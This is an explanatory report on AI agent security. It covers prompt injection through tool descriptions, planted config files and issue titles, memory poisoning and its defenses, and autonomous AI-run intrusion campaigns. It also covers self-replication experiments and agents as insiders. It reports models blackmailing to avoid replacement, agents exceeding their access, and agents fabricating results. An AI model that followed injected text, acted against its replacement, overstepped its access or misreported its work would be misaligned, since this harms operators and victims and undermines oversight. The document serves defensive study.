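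Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools, because it chooses among them by reading their descriptions. Chu describes malicious tool servers that an agent cannot tell from legitimate ones, with instructions in the descriptions that lead it to send out sensitive data. Most of these servers use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on the vendor Ox Security's analysis of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and in 26% of the suspicious agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job. These percentages cover only suspicious components, so they do not measure how common poisoned tools are overall. Ox also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on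 their publishers' own machines, where a customer cannot inspect the code.

An attacker who can replace part of the harness does not need to persuade the model. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. They collected information about developers' machines, tried to install a backdoor, and may have affected up to 5,000 users. The malware was conventional, but its location was unusually useful to attackers because developers' machines often hold cloud credentials.

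### The agent's own memory and settings

Injected text usually loses its effect when a session ends, but it can last longer if the agent copies it into something it will read again, such as its stored memory. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate, even though the attacker could only send the agent ordinary queries. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that memory poisoning is still mostly confined to demonstrations by researchers.

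However, settings are already a real target. In Forever's test, when Codex was given any task in a folder containing the planted AGENTS.md, it first changed its own settings. Every later Codex session on that computer would then run the attacker's command, whatever project the user had open.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) asked how much the operating system can do about this. They define self-state as the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape an agent's later behaviour. Their attacker has no access to the machine and can only put text where the agent will read it. The study assumes that this text has already taken control of the agent, and measures what happens when the agent corrupts its own files using permissions it legitimately has. It does not measure how often injection works.

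A security check is based on limited information about an operation, such as which account requested it, which file it affects and what kind of change it makes. An attacker's write and a legitimate update to the same file can be identical in all of these respects, and any rule that depends only on that information must then allow both or block both. For example, a rule that lets an agent record useful facts in its memory file also lets it record false ones in the same way.

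To measure this, Chen and colleagues built a small agent on Linux and collected 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, poisoned text led the model to make a lasting change to its own state. In the other 20, the researchers made changes such as deletions directly from the agent's account. For comparison, they recorded four kinds of normal work (coding, research, operations and general assistance), including 60 runs held back to count false alarms.

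The first defenses tested were meant to stop six ways of altering or removing the agent's main memory file. Making the file read-only stopped three of them. Giving ownership of the read-only file to the system administrator stopped four, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger mechanisms stopped all six, but they also blocked an approved update, so the agent could no longer learn anything.

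Detection had a similar problem. A tool that compares files before and after each run caught 52 of the 55 attacks, but it also flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent had updated its own state. A tool that looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system caught every attack but flagged 58 of the 60 normal runs. One of the most selective methods, a decision tree using the size and timing of writes, raised only three false alarms, but it could be applied to only 23 of the attacks and caught 15. Even at its 5% false-alarm rate, a company with 1,000 similar sessions a day would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

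Recovery worked best. Only the backups that the agent's account could not reach survived an attack that tried to destroy them, and they restored the agent's state in all eight further attacks tested. Someone still has to decide which backup predates the corruption, and restoring an old one discards whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

These percentages come from one small agent and 20 normal scenarios, so they will not carry over to other products, but the logical point about π should. Chen and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that updating memory or settings should be a separate step with its own authorisation, so that a check can distinguish it from other steps.

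### From an issue title to 4,000 downloads

On 21 December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports and requests (called issues) on its GitHub page. According to the company, anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. An attacker could therefore put instructions for the agent in an issue's title.

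That machine was temporary and had no permission to change Cline's source code. But *Clinejection*, in which the researcher Khan published the flaw, describes an indirect route. The agent could tamper with a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. The jobs that publish Cline's nightly test versions used this cache, and their credentials could also publish the versions ordinary users install. The sorting agent's authority therefore extended to Cline's releases, even though each job's permissions looked modest.

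According to Khan, the exposure lasted from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Eight days after it ended, an unknown person used a publishing credential that still worked to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, this person "reportedly" obtained the credential through the flaw in the issue-sorting agent. The release installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a security blog, reports that users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available.

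Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential that day, and it says no malicious code reached anyone. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, but its users normally choose to install it, and the same route would also have delivered malicious code.

### Can anyone remove it?

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. As long as a model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions, defences can only make attacks less likely to succeed, and a filter for known phrases fails because attackers can always reword a request. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

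This argument concerns guarantees and still allows for attacks to succeed very rarely, so the first reply is to train models to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study from the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang and Sweden's KTH. The researchers began by attacking a small model with two automated tools and retraining it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in a test of 40 difficult tasks. New attacks hijacked it in up to 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks, which gave the larger collection more copies but little more variety.

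The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. This matters because a model can resist injection by refusing to handle suspicious material. One filtering tool blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only about 16% of its users' tasks while under attack.

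Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 250 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 71%. The researchers tested attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times, and these attackers broke into at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Attempts are evidently far from independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick tends to resist the next. This helps defenders, but 10% is still a high rate for an agent with a cloud credential.

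Tests on commercial products gave much higher rates. Forever tested the planted file against Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. For Claude Code, it used a different file, which presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway and sent the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. With a captured token, they could take over the account.

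| Target and attack | Measured success |
|---|---|
| Small research model without extra training, automated attack | 69% of 560 tasks |
| Small research models trained with PIPETTE, standard attacks | Under 0.5% of attempts |
| The same approach, attacker rewrites about 250 times | Up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks |
| Codex, planted file installs a package | Over 90% of attempts |
| Claude Code, planted file redirects the login token | About 50% of attempts |
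| Claude Code, planted file runs code in the same session | About 20% of attempts |

Each figure in the lower half of this table comes from one kind of attack on one product, and from a firm that sells protection against it, so these figures don't show that Codex and Claude Code follow most injections. The low figures for PIPETTE cover small models on a public set of test tasks. A company choosing an agent should probably give more weight to the high figures, since an attacker will also look for the one file that works.

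The second reply is to separate planning from reading. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes several such designs, including CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. CaMeL keeps the trusted sequence of steps apart from untrusted material. If the maintenance agent worked this way, it would plan from the operator's request alone. The ticket could fill in a detail, such as the name of a slow page, but could not add a step that redirects the backups. A hostile ticket could still supply a false detail. The agent would also have to plan before reading the ticket, which is awkward when the ticket is what explains the problem. *AgentGuardian* criticises most such systems for fixing the permitted steps before the agent starts work. It proposes instead to record an agent's normal behaviour during a trial period and later block sequences of actions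 that did not occur in it. This assumes that nobody attacks during the trial, and it may block a rare but necessary repair.

The third reply is to limit what the model can do when it is fooled, since it sometimes will be. Abaev and colleagues cite work in which strict rules on the inputs to each tool cut the success rate of attacks to nearly 0%, but people had to write those rules by hand. They note that for an AI travel agent, this could mean listing every permitted destination. The rules are sometimes easier to write for infrastructure, because a company knows the few places where its backups should go. Limiting Cline's sorting agent would have been simpler still. If it could only have read and labelled issues, a hostile title might have caused it to apply the wrong label, but would not have led to the publishing credentials.

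## Attackers who release autonomous programs

An attacker who hijacks the company's maintenance agent is limited to the access that the company gave it. Attackers can also run their own agents against the company's servers from outside. These agents do what the attackers intend, so nobody has to trick them. They start with no access to the company's systems and have to gain it, usually through a software flaw or a stolen credential.

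The autonomy of such a program depends on which decisions its owner still makes. An attack requires choosing the goal and the targets, finding a way in, deciding when to move from looking around to breaking in, and dealing with obstacles. The owner can make these decisions during the attack, write them into the program in advance, or leave them to the program.

### Programs that needed no AI

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It broke into machines by exploiting flaws in common network programs, guessing passwords, and using links between machines that trusted each other's users. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to show how poor network security was and designed the worm to use little computing time and escape notice.

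Morris's copying rule defeated that plan. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. An administrator could have protected a machine by making it always report that it did, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He underestimated how often machines would be checked. Under this rule, a machine checked 71 times ends up with about 11 copies, and one checked 701 times with about 101. Machines across the country slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. The court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he meant to get in without authorisation, not that he meant to do damage.

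Nobody chose the worm's targets or methods after its release, so in one sense it was fully autonomous. But it could only break into computers in the ways Morris had programmed.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this. The computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection, so Stuxnet's operators could not direct it remotely. According to Symantec's 2011 analysis, its developers therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. It spread through USB sticks and local networks and checked each machine for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. Where it found a match, it changed the speed of the motors. It reached about 100,000 computers, but on nearly all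 of them it did nothing except look for others to infect.

Stuxnet's developers could decide so much in advance because they knew one plant in great detail. An agent built on a language model can make some of these decisions once it is inside the target's systems, so its owner needs to know much less about the target.

### What the human still decides

Reports on AI attacks often measure autonomy by the AI's share of the work, which can mislead. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a man who used Google's command-line agent to control eight hijacked computers at a dental clinic. He had jailbroken it, getting the model to ignore its safety training. The security firm TrendAI studied a month of his logs and found that the AI had written 89% of the text, run all the commands and done 90% of the debugging. Yet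 he still made most of the decisions, typing in what he wanted at each stage.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that AI did a similar share of the tactical work, 80 to 90%, in a campaign whose operators had given up more control. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. After the operators named a target, instances of Claude Code mapped its network, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way to exploit one. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. People approved the use of those credentials to go further into the network and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator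 for two to ten minutes.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also had their harness split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless, so only the harness contained the full plan. Safety training is a weak defence against this, because a security tester might reasonably ask for any one of those jobs.

The operator of a later campaign, Operation Snowball, did not approve each step. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, found the attacker's working directory open to the internet, containing more than 70 session transcripts. For over two weeks, an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash had attacked a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. The operator gave the agent a range of network addresses, put three machines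 off limits and asked about the vulnerabilities it had listed. Other messages were as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one technique, the agent tried another without asking. It also wrote a replacement for a tool that the software had blocked.

The Snowball operator had decided beforehand how the agent would score its break-ins. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the agent treated the campaign as a game and gave itself up to 50 points for a server and 2,000 for the security platform. A scoring rule like this gives an agent a reason to go after some systems more than others without specifying how to attack them. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the agent was not rogue and had done what its operator set it up to do.

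Another operator appears to have made even fewer decisions. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters investigation from October 2026, describes a person who ran agents through Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating them. The person's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents then worked on each website for hours. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server.

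Google found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Software companies' security patches trigger its attacks, so no person has to start each one. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the framework continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers which flaw the patch fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it. The owner still had to set up the system and presumably chose the kind of victim, since the stolen data came mostly from French media, entertainment and education sites.

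| Case | What the owner decided | What the software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | All methods and rules, before release | Nothing beyond those rules |
| Dental clinic (2026) | Each stage of the work | How to carry it out |
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Targets, each break-in, use of stolen credentials, data to take | Methods and order of steps |
| Snowball (2026) | Address range, forbidden machines, successive goals | Methods, when to break in, what to do when blocked |
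| Cairn operator (2026) | Kind of site, preferred tactics | Nearly everything after that |
| exploit_agent (2026) | Set-up and, presumably, kind of victim | Which flaws to exploit and when |

### Scale and cost

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A year later, the Cairn operator's agents tried more than 1,200 websites in a few weeks and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge, who found the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per site attempted. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours.

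These figures are less certain than they look. Arab48 (2026) reports in *مشغّل واحد استخدم وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي في اختراق سيبراني لأكثر من 100 موقع* that NorForge warned the cost is approximate, because the firm had no usage data and inferred the model from the name of one component. NorForge also examined a larger set of more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 control panels and estimated that about 10% succeeded, though the groups behind them had different goals and standards of success.

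The damage also varied widely among the companies described as breached. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the attackers had reached a standalone product-support site. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier, and the farm-equipment maker Deere had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took.

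The agents' own reports are an even weaker source. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results to GTG-1002 and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. The most alarming claim about Snowball is that the agent reached millions of patient records. That claim comes from the agent's reports, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear does not say whether it checked with any victim. False reports also slow attackers down, because a person has to check them.

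Even so, $4 an attempt changes which targets are worth attacking. A skilled human intruder would rarely spend a day on a small shop's website, but at this price an attacker can afford to try thousands of them. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes criminals who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, at a cost to the account holder of over $100,000 a day in some cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

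Defenders have some advantages. Snowball's agent got into some machines through flaws public since 2013 and 2020, and it reported reaching the patient database through an unchanged default password. Google's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, says that these frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity", although Google expects the attacks to become stealthier. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

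### Was there a first fully automated attack?

Google said in its November 2026 report that it had identified attackers who used AI "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*. The report led to headlines about the first fully automated cyberattack, but this claim covers only finding a flaw and getting in, not what happens afterwards. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords. However, as NDTV points out, Google does not give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to the theft. Someone may have stolen the data in a more ordinary way and kept it on the same server.

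Whether exploit_agent came first also depends on what has to be automatic. If the only requirement is that nobody intervenes between the program's release and the damage, the Morris worm met it in 1988. If the AI must also choose its own methods, the Cairn operator's agents, which had been attacking sites since 25 September 2026, are a strong candidate. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* describes another candidate, a group of agents whose operator assigned them jobs over Telegram and let them run whole intrusions unattended.

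Google's emphasis on discovery supports its case less than it seems to. exploit_agent had a large hint, because a patch shows that somebody has found a flaw and roughly where it is. The Cairn agents that got in through the control panel apparently had no such hint. If full automation means that the AI chooses its own goal, none of these attacks was fully automated.

Anthropic had made a similar claim a year earlier, calling GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The word "largely" matters because a person approved the move to active exploitation. People tend to omit such qualifications when they repeat these claims. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* notes that the security firm Dream called a July 2026 attack "near-autonomous" and that most coverage dropped the "near".

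In April 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google had not yet widely observed mass attacks run entirely by agents. This is significant, though it is best read as a statement about what Google itself had seen. By the autumn, Google had described a criminal group that took over an organisation's cloud systems to run a multi-agent attack framework. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that the group's mass exploitation campaign took six hours.

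### Counting reported attacks

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of having used it. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. In 197 of the 289, the AI only assisted a person, for instance by cloning a voice for a fraudulent phone call. The database classes another 67 as semi-autonomous and the remaining 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. The combined share of these last two groups rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% so far in 2026.

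For 146 of the attacks, an AI provider, a victim, a government or the main investigator confirmed the use of AI and gave evidence such as recovered prompts. For another 110, the use of AI is inferred, often from code that looks machine-written. The remaining 33 rest on thin or second-hand reports. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

The database's maintainers warn that they count published reports, not attacks. Part of the increase may come from security firms looking harder for AI and gaining publicity when they find it. The figures do not show what share of cyberattacks involve AI, or whether AI has made attacks more common overall.

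The known cases are probably also biased in the other direction, towards careless operators. Researchers found the Cairn panels, Snowball, exploit_agent and the agents that CloudSEK describes because the operators had left their servers open to anyone. GTG-1002 was discovered because it used a commercial model whose provider monitors its customers. A careful attacker running a freely downloadable model on private hardware would avoid both kinds of discovery.

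### Agents that copy themselves

The Morris worm spread by copying itself, but none of the AI campaigns above depended on an agent doing so. An agent has more to copy than the worm did. Unless it relies on a model running elsewhere, it has to copy the model's weights, which can take up more than 100 gigabytes, along with its harness and the software that runs the model.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who work with the research group Palisade, tested whether current models could break into a machine and copy themselves onto it. In earlier experiments, researchers had given the agent access to the destination machine, but here it had to break in first. The team set up two isolated environments on a server, one holding the agent and the other a web application with a single deliberate flaw. One prompt told the agent to exploit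 the application, obtain login details and install a working copy of the model and harness on the target, and the agent received no human help after that. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

The researchers could test true self-copying only with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they used several from the Qwen family. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well those models can break into a computer and install a model on it, which is most of what self-replication requires but not all of it.

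| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

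Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals. That seems right for open-weight models, since an attacker can remove their safety training, and the Snowball transcripts contain no refusals. For a commercial model, a refusal is a real obstacle, so the lower rates, which include refusals, are also relevant.

Gaining control of the target was often easier than copying the weights. Claude Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only eight. The larger Qwen model gained control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, and its usual problem was handing the copying over to a second agent. Engineering problems like these may be easier to fix than a lack of hacking skill, and Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

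The researchers then had copies attack further machines. Starting from a copy that an agent had already installed, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs on the next target and 6% on the one after. If these rates and the 19% for the first target were independent, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed one. It started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The last copy was working and could have continued, but the researchers stopped it. A single completed chain shows that such chains are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

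### From a test network to the internet

The test targets were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. Each application stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real web applications rarely do. The agents had the target's address, and every target had enough disk space and the powerful graphics processors that large models need. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such processors.

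A worm keeps growing only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it. Suppose each copy can break into 8% of the sites it tries, about the rate of the Cairn campaign, and 57% of break-ins lead to a working copy, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B once it controlled a target. If every site had suitable processors, a copy would need to try about 22 sites to make one new copy. If only one in 100 did, it would need to try about 2,200. The one in 100 figure is invented, and the 8% is generous, because the Cairn operator seems to have used stronger models and access to a website often falls short of control over the machine. Both requirements get easier to meet as smaller models improve.

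Defenders might notice a copy arriving, because it requires a very large file transfer and suddenly increases the load on the processors. But companies that work with AI routinely move such files, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. The prompt ordered the agents to replicate, as an attacker who wants a worm can also do. The experiment therefore did not test whether an agent would replicate unasked and become a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission.

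It is less clear why an attacker would want a self-copying agent. The Cairn operator reached more than 100 companies from a central control panel, without copying a model to any victim's machine. Self-copying would mainly help such an operator keep operating after being discovered. Defenders can stop all the agents that depend on a central panel by shutting it down, but they would have to find every self-sufficient copy. The operator might also have trouble stopping the copies, as Morris did with his worm.

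## The agent as an insider

An attacker's agent working from outside can spend hours finding a way into a single website. A company's own maintenance agent already holds a credential for its servers and cloud account, and the staff rely on it. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the harm that a trusted employee in the same position can do. Much of what they have learned about insider threats applies to agents, but some of it depends on facts about people that are not true of software.

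### What counts as an insider

Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets to use that access, intentionally or not, in a way that could harm the organisation.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cyber-security agency, CISA, separates insiders who mean harm from those who are negligent and those who have accidents. A negligent insider knows the rules and ignores them, for instance by putting off security updates. Emailing a confidential file to a mistyped address is an accident. Security firms often sort insiders into malicious, negligent and compromised instead. Security Magazine defines a compromised insider as someone whose credentials or devices an attacker has taken over. CISA has no such category and counts opening an infected attachment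 as an accident. The compromised category is useful for agents because a hijacked agent fits it better than any other.

These categories can be difficult to apply. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth of the identity-security firm SailPoint says that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. The investigator of the missing firewall logs had the same problem.

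Booth counts AI agents as insiders, but CISA's definition covers only people. When the agency updated its insider threat guide in September 2026, the new material on AI dealt with its use to deceive employees. SecureWorld calls the omission of agents a blind spot, though the five practitioners it quotes all work for security firms. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, then replace "person" with "entity" so that the definition covers AI agents.

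### Twelve days without the passwords

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government. From 2005 he built its new fibre-optic network, which served more than 65 departments by 2008. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), other engineers could also administer the network at first. By spring 2007 Childs had changed the passwords and moved the backup copies of the network's settings off a shared server, so only he could administer it. He later arranged for the main devices to lose their settings if the power failed.

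Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew that only Childs had access. He put off confronting Childs because he needed him to finish the project, and he assumed that an engineer would not damage his own work. Tong had also approved one of the measures that later made it harder to recover control. He approved it as a security precaution for a single department, but Childs then applied it across the city.

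On 9 July 2008, managers told Childs they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that did not work. For the next 12 days the city could not diagnose faults in its network, change the network's settings or add departments. It also postponed a planned power cut because the settings might have been lost. Police arrested Childs on 12 July, and on 21 July he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The city paid consultants $646,000 and used staff time worth $220,000. A court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and later ordered him to repay nearly $1.5 million.

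The network ran without an outage throughout, so Childs argued that he had done no harm. He testified that he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. The managers had asked him for the passwords while a speakerphone was connected to another office, which three experts called unwise. The prosecution said he wanted to make himself impossible to dismiss. Whatever his motive, no fault in his work gave warning that the network's owner could lose control of it. Servers that an agent maintains can likewise run perfectly while their owner has lost control of them.

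### When the agent is the insider

If Childs had told an agent to change the passwords every night and reveal them only to him, he would still have been the insider and the agent his tool. The same is true of the employee who asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs. One way to tell whether the person or the agent is the insider is to imagine an honest person using the same agent in the employee's place. An honest person would not ask the agent to clean up the logs. But an agent that deletes logs to preserve uptime would do so for an honest person too, so the agent is the insider.

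Martin and Mercer compare insiders by how deliberate they are, who directs them, how well they hide, when they became a danger and how much access they have. Applied to Childs and to the maintenance agent, the comparison looks like this:

| Characteristic | Terry Childs | Hijacked agent | Agent with a conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate? | Yes | The attacker's intent, not the agent's | Disputed |
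| Outside direction | None | The stranger who wrote the ticket | None |
| Concealment | Undisclosed remote access, then open refusal | The deletion looks routine | Varies |
| Start of the danger | After he joined | On reading the ticket | In training, or when a task creates the conflict |
| Access | His job's full access, which he made exclusive | Whatever its credential opens | The same, plus any credentials it finds |

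### Access, knowledge, trust and goals

The analogy with human insiders assumes that an agent has legitimate access, knows the system, has its operator's trust, and may pursue goals that conflict with the operator's. Access is the easiest of these to establish, since the company gives the agent credentials. Martin and Mercer note that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role provides. Agents can do this too, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a stray credential during a routine job.

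Childs knew the city's network better than anyone because he had designed it. A new instance of the maintenance agent starts with only the text its harness supplies, but it can read the company's documentation and settings in minutes. Agents are worse at predicting how people will respond. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of agents inside four AI companies, describes them as strong at engineering work that is easy to check but much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

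Trustworthiness is harder to compare between people and AI. Martin and Mercer judge it by benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and think that all but the first apply reasonably well to AI. An employer can interview a person and check references, but has to test an agent and watch its work. Checks on people can fail too, as when Childs gave San Francisco a false account of his criminal record. People may also trust a model too much because it is nearly always right, and then miss the one falsehood that does serious damage.

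The premise about goals is the most disputed. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI's intent could come from its design or instructions, or emerge without being in either. But they argue that current models lack self-awareness in the human sense, and that what looks like calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction. For security purposes, it is enough that a model's actions consistently work towards something its operator does not want, even if the model has no human-like intent.

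### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic tried to produce such a conflict in its June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, by giving models access to a fictional company's email. Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that the emails in the original version of the test implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

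Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune (2025) reports that in another scenario, most models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and his agenda.

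These scenarios were contrived. Anthropic left the models few other ways to achieve their goals and acknowledged that it had put the important facts unusually close together. Real inboxes seldom contain a replacement notice next to a compromising secret. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may have been continuing a story in which blackmail seemed the likely next step.

One result counts against the explanation that the model was knowingly role-playing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Knowing role-play should have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison is only suggestive because, as Martin and Mercer point out, a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

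The study shows that a model can act against its operator without an attacker or any instruction to do harm. It does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary company, and its rates are for models that their developers have since replaced. In its own assessment, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations, and it knew of no agent outside such demonstrations that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

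### What does not carry over

Employers rely partly on the threat of punishment to deter insiders. It presumably deters many others, though it did not stop Childs or Davis Lu, a developer whose hidden code locked out his employer's staff when the company disabled his account. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Its developer can change the model by penalising bad behaviour in training, but only if someone notices the behaviour.

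If one of a company's 100 AI agents misbehaves, the other 99 are suspect too, because they share its model. By contrast, a company that dismisses one of 100 engineers loses only 1% of them. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action works because two employees rarely want the same illicit thing or make the same mistake. The rule is less effective when the approvers are copies of the same model.

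Agents also leave less time to react. PocketOS lost its database to an agent in nine seconds. Childs, by contrast, was the only administrator for more than a year before the confrontation, so his managers had time to act, though they wasted most of it.

In other ways an agent is much easier to test than a person. A company with complete records can give the same model the same text and tool results as often as it likes, whereas nobody could rerun the meeting of 9 July to see whether Childs would refuse again. If the model misbehaves in 1% of such runs, 300 independent replays have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The company can also leave a fake password in a file and see whether the agent uses it, a test that would be expensive and unpleasant to run on every employee. Replays are less informative if the provider has updated the model, or if the decision depended on a live system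 that has since changed.

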